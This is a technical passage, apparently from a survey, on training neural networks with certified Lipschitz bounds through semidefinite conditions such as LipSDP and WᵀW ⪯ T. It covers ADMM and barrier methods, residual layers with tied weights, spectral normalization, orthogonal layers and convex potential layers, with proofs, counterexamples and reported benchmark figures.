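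### Alternating gradient training with a semidefinite program

Pauli and colleagues fixed Λ and separated the two tasks. They kept two copies of the weights: W, which determines the training loss, and W̄, which must satisfy the matrix inequality. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split an optimization problem, then brings the copies together. Each round has three steps:

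1. Train W by gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty for its distance from W̄.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for a new W̄ and ρ, minimizing a weighted sum of ρ and a penalty for the distance from W, subject to the inequality.
3. Add a multiple of the remaining difference W − W̄ to a correction term, which pushes the copies closer together in the next round.

Pauli and colleagues recommend choosing Λ by first training an ordinary or weight-penalized network and running LipSDP on it. A variant of their method uses a fixed bound instead of minimizing ρ. The bound then holds throughout training, but only for W̄, and the copy of the weights that gradient descent has just updated may violate it. Because the loss is not convex, they do not prove that the two copies converge to each other, so a user who needs the guarantee must deploy W̄.

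The MNIST test used images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 96.65% and a LipSDP bound of 96.6. Penalizing the squared weights lowered the bound to 9.49, but accuracy fell to 90.58%. ADMM gave a slightly lower bound of 8.74 and an accuracy of 96.45%. On a two-dimensional problem with three classes, using a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, ADMM lowered the bound from 242 to 67.2 and raised accuracy from 88.66% to 90.56% compared with ordinary training.

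Training on MNIST took 2,566 seconds instead of 56, about 45 times as long. At this network size, the semidefinite program took 111 seconds, less than the 365 seconds for gradient training. But the time for a semidefinite program grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns, and this small network has 10,300 weights. Doubling that number would make the semidefinite step take about eight times as long.

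### Barriers

A barrier method avoids the repeated semidefinite programs. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a multiple of log det M from the training loss, where M is the LipSDP matrix. As M approaches the edge of the admissible set, its determinant approaches zero and the added term grows without limit, so gradient descent with small enough steps stays inside the set. Training must start inside the set, which sufficiently small initial weights ensure. After each step, the algorithm attempts a Cholesky factorization of M, which succeeds only if M is positive definite. The same factorization also gives the inverse of M needed for the gradient. Because M is block-tridiagonal, the computation splits into one small factorization per block.

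The barrier does not need a convex constraint, so Λ can be trained along with the weights. The 2022 paper compares both options with earlier methods on a two-dimensional problem, using two hidden layers of ten tanh neurons and a Lipschitz bound of at most 50. The results are means over 20 starting points.

| Training method | Certified bound | Test accuracy | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
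| Ordinary | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Projection after every step | 48.25 | 90.2% | 7.35 |
| ADMM | 46.08 | 85.1% | 78.72 |
| Barrier, Λ fixed | 47.99 | 90.4% | 1.30 |
| Barrier, Λ trained | 43.94 | 90.3% | 1.15 |

Training Λ made no visible difference to accuracy here, though a problem this small is weak evidence about larger ones. On MNIST, with hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons and a limit of 20, the barrier method reached 98.2% accuracy and a bound of 16.7 in 1.74 times the ordinary training time. The ADMM code reached 88.3% and a bound of 7.8 in 104 times the ordinary time. The barrier method was clearly faster, but the two bounds differ by about a factor of two, so the results do not show which algorithm would be more accurate at the same bound.

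Pauli and colleagues also used the barrier to train the critic of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network. The critic compares real with generated images and in theory must be 1-Lipschitz. Training took 2.4 times as long as with weight clipping, the simplest alternative. The semidefinite program was intractable for the finished critic, and a coarser check could confirm only a Lipschitz bound of about 1.4.

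### Convex programs that free the multiplier

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* criticizes the practice of fixing Λ in advance. It restricts the search, usually requires an additional run of LipSDP on another network, and goes together with a lower slope limit of 0, which discards information when the true limit is higher. The 2025 paper's own method, Lip-Loop, first rewrites each activation as a linear part plus a remainder with slopes between −1 and 1. For ReLU this is the identity

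ReLU(v) = ½v + ½|v|.

For the rewritten network, a change of variables makes the inequality jointly convex in the inverse of the multiplier and the products of that inverse with the weights. The training loss still depends on the original weights, so an equation must link them to the new variables, and this equation again contains a product of unknowns. Lip-Loop handles the equation with ADMM. As in the earlier method, each semidefinite step finds its global optimum, but the whole procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and the time per semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

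On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a bound of 9.8 and an accuracy of 97.1%. In the same comparison, ADMM with a fixed multiplier reached 13.2 and 96.3%, and the barrier method reached 16.9 and 97.2%. Freeing the multiplier may not explain the whole improvement, because Lip-Loop also uses local slope bounds. Its certificate may therefore cover only a limited region of inputs.

For larger networks, the same paper replaces the joint condition with WᵀW ⪯ τI for each layer, which certifies only the product bound. To save more time, it penalizes violations along m randomly chosen directions and their combinations, where m is much smaller than the layer's input dimension n. The paper claims that this preserves the bound with high probability, but a simple case contradicts the claim. If W stretches a single direction by a factor s and sends everything perpendicular to it to zero, the random subspace typically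 contains only a fraction m/n of that direction's squared length. The penalty then allows √τ ≈ s√(m/n), which is a quarter of the true norm when m = n/16. A valid certificate needs each layer's full norm. Even taken at face value, the paper's reported bound of 65,464 for an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet would turn a margin of 10 into a certified radius of about 0.0001.

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, restrict the network to one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output so that they can guarantee the training objective never rises. They start from a trained network and fix its outer weights, its multiplier, and the set of training inputs on which each neuron is active. The output on the training data is then linear in the remaining weights, so minimizing the squared error plus a multiple of ρ is a convex problem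 that a solver can solve exactly. They then recompute the multiplier with LipSDP and repeat. The guarantee holds because the current weights always remain admissible.

The outer weights and the multiplier must come from a network that already has a certificate. For example, in the one-neuron case, no w satisfies the inequality if v² > 2λ, whatever the value of ρ. The resulting network is never worse than the starting one, but it may not be the best overall. Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the method on networks with 100 hidden neurons. On several regression datasets, it gave the lowest median error across clean and deliberately perturbed inputs.

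### A formula in place of a solver

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) attributes the small scale of this kind of training to having to satisfy a matrix inequality at every iteration. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) say that projections and barriers become a major bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons. They distinguish between a convex parameterization, whose parameters must stay within a convex set, and a direct parameterization, whose parameters can be any real numbers. A direct parameterization therefore leaves no constraint to enforce during training.

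The one-neuron network has a simple example. Let p, q and d be any real numbers and set

w = e^d·√2·p/√(1 + p² + q²) and v = e^(−d)·√2·q/√(1 + p² + q²).

Then |wv| = 2|pq|/(1 + p² + q²), which is below 1 because 2|pq| ≤ p² + q². An optimizer can change p, q and d freely, and the neuron is 1-Lipschitz after every step. The corresponding multiplier is λ = e^(−2d), so no solver has to find it.

The formula can produce every pair of weights with |wv| < 1. Without d, it would still always give a valid certificate, but it would produce only weights in the interior of the disc for λ = 1. It could not produce ½tanh(1.9x), for example, although the slope of that function never exceeds 0.95. A formula can therefore give a valid certificate for all parameters and still exclude useful networks. Wang and Manchester later found a direct parameterization that can produce every set of weights LipSDP can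 certify for a feedforward network.

Araujo and colleagues applied the idea to one layer at a time, with the condition WᵀW ⪯ T. They contrast numerical solutions with "analytical" ones, which express T as a formula in W. A solver returns a T that is valid for the current W, but the next gradient step changes W, and the old T may no longer be large enough. With a formula, T updates automatically when W changes. If the formula also takes little computation to evaluate and differentiate, training needs only ordinary gradient descent. With such formulas, the computation that solvers require no longer rules out semidefinite conditions. In 2026, Kuang and colleagues call semidefinite programming "a leading efficient method" for Lipschitz-constrained learning.

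Formulas for T can be restrictive in the same way as the disc. Diagonal dominance is a convenient sufficient condition for T − WᵀW to be positive semidefinite. It requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the earlier choice T = diag(7, 13) is admissible, and T − WᵀW has rows (2, −4) and (−4, 8). The first row is not diagonally dominant, so a formula based on this test cannot return diag(7, 13). Araujo and colleagues also define the admissible T that brings the scaled weight WT^(−1/2) closest to an orthogonal matrix. Finding it requires solving a convex program for each W, which they consider practical only for small examples.

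## The condition WᵀW ⪯ T and the two kinds of layer it certifies

The condition WᵀW ⪯ T is a special case of a larger matrix inequality that also applies to layers with a skip connection. A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of the layer's neurons. Residual networks, which consist of such layers, are easier to train at great depth than plain networks because gradients can travel back along the skip connections without fading.

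### An inequality for layers with a skip connection

Araujo and colleagues consider layers of the form

h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b),

where σ is slope-restricted on [0, 1]. Each column of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron, the same column of G holds its outgoing weights, and H is the matrix of the skip connection. With H = 0 the layer is a network with one hidden layer, and with H = I it is a residual layer. They prove that h is 1-Lipschitz if there is a diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries for which the matrix with block rows

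(I − HᵀH, −HᵀG − WΛ) and (−GᵀH − ΛWᵀ, 2Λ − GᵀG)

is positive semidefinite. This is the general layer inequality.

The proof repeats the LipSDP argument with an extra term for the skip connection. As before, d = x − y is the difference between two inputs, and z is the resulting difference between the outputs of the neurons. The outputs of the layer now differ by Hd + Gz, and the weighted sum of the neurons' inequalities is still

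2zᵀΛ(Wᵀd − z) ≥ 0.

Multiplying the block matrix by the vector (d, z) from both sides and collecting terms gives

‖d‖² − ‖Hd + Gz‖² − 2zᵀΛ(Wᵀd − z) ≥ 0.

Combining the last two inequalities gives ‖Hd + Gz‖² ≤ ‖d‖², so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs. The published proof cites the lemma by Fazlyab and colleagues for the slope restriction. That lemma fails when the multiplier couples neurons, but Λ is diagonal here, so the error does not affect the result.

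When H = 0, the inequality is the LipSDP condition for a network with one hidden layer and a Lipschitz bound of 1. When G = 0 and Λ = 0, it reduces to HᵀH ⪯ I, the condition for a linear layer to be 1-Lipschitz.

Control theorists have studied equations of this form since the 1940s as Lur'e systems, in which a linear system and a fixed nonlinear function form a feedback loop. In the lecture notes *A Control Perspective on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks, Part I*, Hu (2023) treats each layer as one time step of such a system and asks when two trajectories cannot move apart. Hu's version of the inequality contains another positive semidefinite matrix P and guarantees that (x − y)ᵀP(x − y) does not grow from one step to the next. The general layer inequality is the case P = I.

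The inequality can be extended to cover several layers jointly, as in LipSDP. *A Control Perspective on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks, Part II* (Hu, 2023) gives a version for two layers, which allows the first to push two points apart as long as the second brings them back to within their original distance. Constraining each layer separately rules this out, but the condition is much smaller.

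### Why an identity skip connection requires tied weights

For H = I, the top-left block I − HᵀH is zero. Araujo and colleagues observe that G can then be −WΛ. A short derivation shows that it must be. Suppose that a positive semidefinite matrix has block rows (0, B) and (Bᵀ, D). For any number t, multiplying it by the vector (td, z) from both sides gives

2t·dᵀBz + zᵀDz ≥ 0.

If dᵀBz were not zero, a large t of the opposite sign would make the left-hand side negative. So B = 0. In the general layer inequality B = −G − WΛ, and therefore

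G = −WΛ.

The weights are tied, meaning that each neuron's outgoing weights are its incoming weights multiplied by −λᵢ, where λᵢ ≥ 0.

The only remaining requirement is that 2Λ − ΛWᵀWΛ be positive semidefinite. If every λᵢ is positive, multiplying by Λ⁻¹ from both sides turns this into WᵀW ⪯ 2Λ⁻¹. With T = 2Λ⁻¹, the condition is

WᵀW ⪯ T,

and the layer is x ↦ x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), the residual form.

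A single neuron with a one-dimensional input shows where the sign and the factor 2 come from. The slope of x + gσ(wx + b) is 1 + gws, where s is the slope of the activation and lies between 0 and 1. For the slope to stay between −1 and 1, g and w must have opposite signs and |gw| must be at most 2. With g = −λw, the bound on |gw| becomes λ ≤ 2/w², which is equivalent to w² ≤ T for T = 2/λ.

In more dimensions, opposite signs become opposite directions. Tying could in principle be a weakness of the certificate, which might reject good layers with untied weights. For ReLU it is a property of the layers themselves, as another short derivation shows. Consider x + g·ReLU(wᵀx + b), where g and w are now vectors, in the region where the neuron is active. A step p perpendicular to w passes through the layer unchanged, so its length has no room to grow. Now take the step p + εw, where ε is a small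 number. Its squared length is ‖p‖² + ε²‖w‖², and the squared length of the output is

‖p‖² + 2ε‖w‖²pᵀg + terms in ε².

If pᵀg is not zero, a small ε of the right sign makes the output longer than the input. So g must be perpendicular to every p that is perpendicular to w, which makes g a multiple of w. For example, with w = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 0.1), the layer stretches some directions by a factor of √1.01, even though g is nearly a multiple of w. In a wider layer, the same argument applies wherever only one neuron is active.

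Tied weights limit what one residual layer can do. Its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is always symmetric, so the layer can shrink or reflect its input locally but cannot rotate it. Two layers together can rotate it, because two reflections make a rotation. Shrinking the skip connection or accepting a bound slightly above 1 loosens the tie between the weights, since either change makes the top-left block positive and leaves some freedom in G. The layer's input and output must also have the same dimension. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) removes this restriction by placing orthogonal convolutions before and after the residual layer.

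### Proofs for the linear and the residual form

The central theorem of Araujo and colleagues starts from any weight matrix W and any invertible diagonal matrix T with WᵀW ⪯ T. It has two parts:

1. The linear form x ↦ WT^(−1/2)x + b is 1-Lipschitz.
2. The residual form x ↦ x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b) is 1-Lipschitz if σ is ReLU, tanh or sigmoid.

The inverse square root of T exists because T is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is at least the squared length of the corresponding column of W, and none is zero because T is invertible.

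The first part takes one line:

‖WT^(−1/2)d‖² = dᵀT^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2)d ≤ dᵀT^(−1/2)·T·T^(−1/2)d = ‖d‖².

For the second part, the general layer inequality already gives a proof, with Λ = 2T⁻¹. A direct proof expands the squared distance between the two outputs:

‖d − 2WT⁻¹z‖² = ‖d‖² − 4zᵀT⁻¹Wᵀd + 4zᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹z.

Since WᵀW ⪯ T, the last term is at most 4zᵀT⁻¹z. Hence

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4zᵀT⁻¹(Wᵀd − z) ≤ ‖d‖².

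The final step uses the slope restriction of each neuron, weighted by the positive entries of T⁻¹.

This bound is much better than the one from the triangle inequality, which is 1 + L for a residual layer x + F(x) when F has Lipschitz constant L. Here L can be 2, so the triangle inequality would give a bound of 3. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) point out in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1 + L is hard to improve on if all we know about F is L.

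Keeping track of both steps in the proof gives the exact amount of length that the layer loses. With u = T⁻¹z,

‖d‖² − ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = 4zᵀT⁻¹(Wᵀd − z) + 4uᵀ(T − WᵀW)u.

For ReLU, the first term is zero if each neuron is either active at both x and y or inactive at both. The second term shrinks as T approaches WᵀW, so choosing T as small as the condition allows helps limit the loss of length. But there is usually no smallest T. For the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), both diag(9, 9) and diag(7, 13) satisfy the condition, and lowering any diagonal entry of either would violate it. Neither matrix is below the other in the semidefinite order.

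Of the two proofs, only the one for the residual form uses the fact that T is diagonal. For the same matrix W, the choice T = WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and satisfies the condition with equality. With this T, the Jacobian of the residual form has rows (−5/3, −4/3) and (4/3, 5/3) where only the first neuron is active. It maps (1, 1) to (−3, 3), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at least 3. Off-diagonal entries in T⁻¹ couple the neurons, and the slope restriction on each neuron then no longer guarantees that zᵀT⁻¹(Wᵀd − z) is non-negative.

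If a column of W is zero, a formula that computes T from the Gram matrix may return a zero on the diagonal, and T⁻¹ does not exist. Araujo and colleagues therefore state a variant with a diagonal matrix Γ in place of T⁻¹ and the condition

ΓWᵀWΓ ⪯ Γ,

in which entries of Γ may be zero. With Λ = 2Γ, this is the requirement 2Λ − ΛWᵀWΛ ⪰ 0 from the derivation above, before the division by Λ. An implementation can also put any positive number in the problematic entry of T. The choice makes no difference to the layer, since that column of WT⁻¹ is zero in any case.

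### GroupSort and other activations

The two forms differ in which activations they allow. A linear form can be followed by any 1-Lipschitz activation, and the whole layer stays 1-Lipschitz because Lipschitz constants multiply. One such activation is GroupSort, which divides the outputs of a linear map into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Both are popular in 1-Lipschitz networks because sorting only rearranges numbers, so gradients keep their length when they pass back through the activation.

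GroupSort is not slope-restricted, since each of its outputs depends on a whole group of inputs. Araujo and colleagues note that their theorem on the residual form therefore does not apply to it. An example shows that the result itself is false for GroupSort. Take W = T = I and let σ be MaxMin, with the larger number first. The inputs (0, 4) and (1, 3) differ by (−1, 1), and after sorting, (4, 0) and (3, 1) differ by (1, −1). The layer x − 2σ(x) then has outputs that differ by

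(−1, 1) − 2(1, −1) = (−3, 3),

three times as far apart as the inputs.

No other outgoing weights would make this layer useful. To be 1-Lipschitz, x + Gσ(x) must not stretch any direction where σ leaves the order unchanged or where it swaps the two numbers. So both I + G and I + GP must have norm at most 1, where P is the matrix that swaps two coordinates. This requires the symmetric parts of G and GP to be negative semidefinite. If −G has rows (α, β) and (γ, δ), all four numbers must be non-negative, and the two-by-two test gives

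αδ ≥ ((β + γ)/2)² ≥ βγ ≥ ((α + δ)/2)² ≥ αδ.

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every step is an equality and all four entries are equal. The layer then depends on σ(x) only through the sum of its coordinates. Sorting does not change the sum, so the layer is linear.

MaxMin can also be a whole layer instead of the activation inside one. The residual form with one ReLU neuron, w = (−1, 1), T = 2 and zero bias maps (x₁, x₂) to

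(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)),

which is the larger number followed by the smaller. Since wᵀw = 2, the condition holds with equality and certifies that MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz.

This certificate depends on how one writes the function. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, rewrite MaxMin with two ReLU neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and a skip connection that copies x₂ to both outputs. The best bound they obtain from slope restriction is √2. The two neurons are never active together, but slope restriction does not rule this out. If both were active, both outputs would equal x₁, and a change in x₁ would grow by a factor of exactly √2.

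Such losses multiply in deep networks. For a five-layer MaxMin network with 32 units per layer, trained on MNIST, the rewriting gives a Lipschitz bound of 388, worse than the product bound of 298. Pauli and colleagues drop slope restriction, which sorting does not satisfy, and instead use the facts that sorting is 1-Lipschitz and preserves the sum of each group. Their bound for the same network is 225.

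In the residual form too, a scalar activation must be non-decreasing as well as 1-Lipschitz, as Murari and colleagues require. Together, these two properties are equivalent to slope restriction on [0, 1]. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) states the result for any 1-Lipschitz activation, with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid as examples. The examples are correct, but the result fails for the absolute value, which is also 1-Lipschitz, because x − 2|x| has slope 3 for negative x.

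### When the condition is exact

A sufficient condition may reject layers that are in fact 1-Lipschitz. For the linear form, WᵀW ⪯ T rejects none, because the inequality in the one-line proof holds for every d only if the condition does. For the residual form with ReLU, the answer depends on which neurons can be active at the same time. Where h is differentiable, its Jacobian is

I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ,

where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Define the scaled weight V = WT^(−1/2). Diagonal matrices commute, so the Jacobian equals I − 2VDVᵀ. If all neurons are active, D = I and the eigenvalues are 1 − 2s² for the singular values s of V, together with the eigenvalue 1 for any direction that V does not reach. They all lie between −1 and 1 exactly when no singular value exceeds 1. Multiplying WᵀW ⪯ T by T^(−1/2) from both sides gives VᵀV ⪯ I, which is the same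 requirement. The condition is therefore necessary whenever some input activates all neurons together.

The earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has linearly independent columns, so some input activates both neurons whatever the biases are. T = diag(7, 13) satisfies the condition, and the Jacobian at such an input has eigenvalues −1 and about 0.80. Lowering the first diagonal entry of T to 6 violates the condition. One eigenvalue becomes −1.23, so the layer stretches the corresponding direction by 23%.

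If no input activates all the neurons, the condition can be too strict. Let the input be a single number, and let W be the row (1, −1), so that one neuron receives x and the other −x. With T = I and zero biases, the layer is

x − 2(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) = −x,

which is 1-Lipschitz. But WᵀW has an eigenvalue of 2, so the condition rejects T = I. With both biases equal to 1, the two neurons are active together for x between −1 and 1, and there the layer equals −3x.

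The condition contains no biases, so it has to cover every choice of them. For any W, large enough positive biases make all the neurons active near x = 0. A ReLU residual layer with given W and T is therefore 1-Lipschitz for every choice of biases exactly when WᵀW ⪯ T. Biases change during training, so a designer needs a guarantee that holds for all of them.

The same equivalence holds for tanh, because its slope is 1 at zero and, with zero biases, all the neurons have that slope at x = 0. For the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds ¼, the condition is four times as strict as necessary. The Jacobian of a certified sigmoid layer has eigenvalues between ½ and 1, so every direction keeps at least half its length locally. Replacing the 2 in the residual form with 8 would still give a 1-Lipschitz layer and would restore the eigenvalue range of −1 to 1.

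### What T adds to a norm bound

Because WᵀW ⪯ T is equivalent to ‖V‖ ≤ 1, one could object that the unification is unsurprising. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its matrix has norm at most 1, and everyone who designed such layers knew this. If the condition only restates that fact for V, we would expect all the existing methods to satisfy it.

For the linear form the objection is correct. The layer is x ↦ Vx + b, and every matrix V with norm at most 1 is available with T = I. Allowing other T adds no layers. Hu's lecture notes make the same point from the other direction. Setting H = 0, G = I and Λ = I in the general inequality leaves only ‖W‖ ≤ 1, and Hu remarks that this recovers spectral normalization, orthogonal layers and almost-orthogonal layers. A different multiplier would not help, because a Schur complement turns the inequality for this layer into

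WᵀW ⪯ 2Λ⁻¹ − Λ⁻² = I − (I − Λ⁻¹)²,

and the right-hand side is largest when Λ = I.

For the residual form with ReLU, the objection also goes a long way. ReLU satisfies ReLU(tu) = t·ReLU(u) for every positive t, so half of the scaling can move inside the activation:

2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b) = 2WT^(−1/2)σ(T^(−1/2)Wᵀx + T^(−1/2)b) = 2Vσ(Vᵀx + b′),

where b′ = T^(−1/2)b. The layer is therefore

x ↦ x − 2Vσ(Vᵀx + b′) with ‖V‖ ≤ 1,

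and T has disappeared from the function. For example, a neuron with w = (3, 4), T = 25 and bias 10 computes the same thing as one with v = (0.6, 0.8), T = 1 and bias 2. Araujo and colleagues write that any new solution T leads to new network structures. With ReLU, which they used in all their experiments, a new T gives a new way to parameterize functions that were already available with T = I.

Deep networks can also work without T. Murari and colleagues study residual layers whose weight matrices have norm at most 1 and no further scaling. They prove that ReLU networks of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for which two properties are sufficient. The networks must be able to match any two values that the Lipschitz bound permits at two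 points, and the pointwise maximum and minimum of two network functions must also be network functions. The second property comes from the layer that computes MaxMin.

The first theorem requires that width and depth both be free to grow. It doesn't limit the norm of the initial linear map, so the whole network must be kept 1-Lipschitz separately during training. A second theorem fixes the width and inserts linear maps with limited norms between the residual layers, which automatically makes the network 1-Lipschitz.

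Even the factor 2 and the tied weights can be derived another way. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) start from a convex function, the sum of φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ) over all neurons, where φ has derivative σ. Its gradient is Wσ(Wᵀx + b), so the weights are tied. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, a gradient descent step of size at most 2/L never moves two points farther apart. The argument extends to every admissible T if we divide the term for neuron i by the corresponding entry of T. The function is still convex, and its gradient, WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), has Lipschitz constant at most ‖V‖² ≤ 1. A step of size 2 is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and this step is the residual form.

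The residual layer can also be derived without the semidefinite condition, but the condition explains more than the norm bound alone. The norm bound concerns linear maps and does not show that a layer with a skip connection could still have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The general layer inequality covers both kinds of layer, and setting H = I determines the outgoing weights, their sign and the largest factor that keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz, without any prior guess about convex functions.

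T also matters to the function itself when the activation is not ReLU. For tanh, the layer in terms of V is

x − 2VT^(−1/2)tanh(T^(1/2)Vᵀx + b).

In a tanh layer, T determines how soon each neuron saturates. With a single neuron, a one-dimensional input and V = 1, setting T = 1 gives x − 2tanh(x), and setting T = 100 gives x − 0.2tanh(10x). Both functions have slope −1 at zero, but the first differs from the identity by up to 2 and the second by at most 0.2. When T = 1, the incoming weight cannot exceed 1, so a single neuron cannot produce the second function.

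For ReLU, the strongest reply is that a formula for T keeps ‖V‖ ≤ 1 during training without constraining W. Hu adds that such formulas are easier to find for WᵀW ⪯ T than for the general inequality, in which H, G and W depend on one another. With the simpler condition, a designer only has to find T as a function of W, and inverting T takes almost no computation because T is diagonal.

The formula chosen for T affects which layers training can reach and how it reaches them. With a single weight w, the condition is w² ≤ T. The formula T = w² satisfies it and gives V = w/|w|, which is always 1 or −1, so the gradient with respect to w is zero and training cannot change V. The formula T = 1 + w² also satisfies it and gives V = w/√(1 + w²), which training can move to any value between −1 and 1 except the endpoints.

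## Spectral normalization, orthogonal layers and convex potential layers as choices of T

The simplest choice of T is a multiple of the identity, T = tI, which treats all neurons alike. It satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T exactly when t ≥ ‖W‖², so the smallest valid choice is T = ‖W‖²I. With this T, the linear form becomes x ↦ Wx/‖W‖ + b, which is spectral normalization, and the residual form becomes the convex potential layer (CPL). Both methods predate the condition and came from work on quite different problems.

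### Spectral normalization

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) aims to stabilize the training of image generators. A discriminator network learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. Training can fail in two ways. If the real and generated images do not overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly with a gradient of zero, and the generator stops learning. In other cases, the gradient of the best discriminator is unbounded. Earlier methods penalized the gradient only at sampled images, whereas dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm limits the gradient everywhere.

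An older method, weight normalization, scales each row of W to length 1. Miyato and colleagues point out that the norm of the result can still be as large as the square root of the number of rows, which happens when all rows are equal. The semidefinite condition also shows the problem. Transposing a matrix does not change its norm, so we can look at columns instead. Scaling each column to length 1 means choosing T as the diagonal of WᵀW. Then T − WᵀW has a zero diagonal, and the only positive semidefinite matrix with a zero diagonal is the zero matrix, so this T is admissible only if the columns of W are already orthogonal.

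Spectral normalization makes the overall size of W irrelevant, since 2W and W give the same layer. This removes only one degree of freedom, though that leaves nothing to train in a layer with a single weight. The layer's norm is always exactly 1, so any stronger contraction must come from elsewhere, such as a separate trainable factor.

### Power iteration and the certificate

A full singular value decomposition at every training step would take too long. Miyato and colleagues instead keep two unit vectors u and v for each matrix and update them by power iteration, multiplying once by W and once by Wᵀ. They then estimate the spectral norm as uᵀWv. The weights change little between training steps, so one update per step usually keeps the estimate close.

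Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so until it converges, its estimate s is too low and T = s²I violates WᵀW ⪯ T. The linear form then has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖/s. The residual form has a larger constant, because its Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1 − 2‖W‖²/s² where all its ReLU neurons are active. If s is 1% too low, the constant is about 1.010 for the linear form and 1.041 for the residual form. Over 100 layers, the product bounds grow to 2.7 and about 54. The network's true constant may be much smaller, but nobody has proved that it is at most 1, so a radius computed with L = 1 is not a certificate.

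During training such errors do little harm, because the certificate concerns only the final weights. Meunier and colleagues, who use power iteration in CPL, run one iteration per training step and 100 before certifying. They consider this sufficient, but it may not be if the starting vector is random. Suppose W has one singular value of 1 and 2,000 of 0.99. A random vector's component along the top direction is typically about 45 times smaller than the rest of the vector. After 100 iterations it is still about six times smaller, and the estimate is 0.990 rather than 1. Starting from the vector refined during training helps, but the estimate is still a lower bound, and the certificate needs an upper bound.

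The condition also holds when T is the identity multiplied by an upper bound on ‖W‖². For every positive integer k, one such bound is the k-th root of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (WᵀW)ᵏ. For the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), where ‖W‖² = 9, this bound is 10 for k = 1, 9.055 for k = 2 and 9.0003 for k = 4.

Computing the spectral norm of a convolution is difficult in practice because the matrix is large. With 60 channels and images of 32 × 32 pixels, it has 61,440 rows. Meunier and colleagues justify the approximation by saying that computing the spectral norm is NP-hard, which is true of some other matrix norms, but the spectral norm can be computed in polynomial time.

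Miyato and colleagues avoid this large matrix by reshaping the convolution's kernel into a small one, with a row for each output channel, and normalizing that instead. Its norm can differ from the convolution's. For example, with a single channel and a 3 × 3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3, the reshaped matrix has norm 1, but the convolution turns a constant image of ones into threes everywhere except at the border. In general, the norm of a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 can be up to 3 times that of its reshaped kernel, because each pixel enters up to nine output positions. A known factor matters little for stabilizing a discriminator, but a certificate has to include it for every layer. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) runs power iteration on the convolution itself, alternately applying the convolution and its transpose, so the estimate converges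 to the norm that the condition requires.

### Orthogonal layers

Spectral normalization sets the largest singular value to 1 but may leave the others small. The example matrix has singular values 3 and 1. After normalization, the layer preserves the length of (1, −1)'s orthogonal counterpart (1, 1) and reduces that of (1, −1) to a third. Ten such layers would shrink (1, −1) by a factor of 59,049, and backpropagated gradients shrink in the same way. Miyato and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the smaller singular values can vary, since a discriminator can then give its features different weights. In a certified classifier, this shrinkage reduces the margins, while the radius formula still uses L = 1.

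Orthogonal layers make every singular value equal to 1. They take T = I and satisfy the condition with equality, WᵀW = I, which requires W to have at least as many rows as columns. A layer that reduces the dimension can have orthonormal rows instead. WᵀW is then a projection, so WᵀW ⪯ I still holds, though not with equality.

The condition confirms that these layers are 1-Lipschitz, but it provides no method for keeping W orthogonal during training. The orthogonal matrices do not form a convex set (the midpoint of I and −I is zero), and an ordinary gradient step leaves the set. Two common methods start from a skew-symmetric matrix A (Aᵀ = −A) and compute W as either the Cayley transform (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) or the matrix exponential of A.

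### From a flow to the convex potential layer

Meunier and colleagues started from a view of residual networks as discretized flows. A residual layer x ↦ x + F(x) is one step of Euler's method for the differential equation dx/dt = F(x), which describes a point moving with velocity F(x). They asked when two solutions x and y of this equation can never move apart. Their squared distance changes at the rate

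d/dt ‖x − y‖² = 2(x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)).

Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a skew-symmetric matrix. If A is skew-symmetric, then dᵀAd = 0 for every vector d, so the rate depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian of F. If that part is negative semidefinite everywhere, the distance never grows.

This is hard to enforce for a general F, so Meunier and colleagues chose

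F(x) = −∇f(x) + Ax,

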